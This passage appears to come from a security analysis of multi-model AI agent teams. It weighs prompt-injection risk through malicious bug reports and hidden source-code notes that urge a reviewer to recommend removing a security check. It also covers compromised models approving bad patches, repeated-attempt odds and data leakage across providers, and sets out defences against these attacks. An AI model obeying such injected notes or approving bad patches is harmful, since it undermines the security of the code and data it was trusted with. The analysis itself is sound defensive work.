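| Both the executor and the verifier | 10% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The first row applies when each agent's tools let it do harm on its own. If the planner, the executor and the verifier can all send data outside the company, using three different models gives an attacker three different targets and raises the risk. In a vote, the other two models can overrule one that has been fooled. A verifier offers similar protection only if the executor can't upload or publish anything until the verifier approves it.

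If each report has a 5.3% chance of success and the results are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different reports has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 1% success rate, the chance is still about 40%.

Cutting costs can also weaken a mixed team. A cheap model saves the most money as the executor, but the executor usually reads the most outside text. If the cheap model is easier to fool than the others, using it in that role makes the team easier to attack.

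A reviewer without editing rights can still pass on an attack. Rubber Duck's reviewer can't change files, but the main agent reads its comments and may act on them. Suppose an attacker hides a note in the source code that tells reviewers to recommend removing a security check. If the reviewer repeats that advice, the main agent receives it from a source it has reason to trust. The harness should therefore require the same approval for a reviewer's suggested changes as for any others.

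An attacker might also compromise a model itself, for instance by tampering with its weights or breaking into the provider's systems. The other models can outvote a compromised voter, but a compromised executor can do damage as soon as it has tools, and a compromised verifier can approve bad patches or block good ones.

Voting doesn't protect confidential data, because every voter has already read it. If each provider independently has a 1% chance of leaking the shop's code in a given year, sending the code to three providers raises the chance of a leak to about 3%. A gateway that holds all the keys adds to this risk.

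Some defences work without a second model. The shop can deny the executor access to customer data and block uploads to unknown addresses. It can also give the verifier only the patch and the test results, so it never reads the malicious bug report. These measures limit what a successful attack can do. In a fair security test, the single-model team would have the same restrictions and run on whichever model is hardest to fool.
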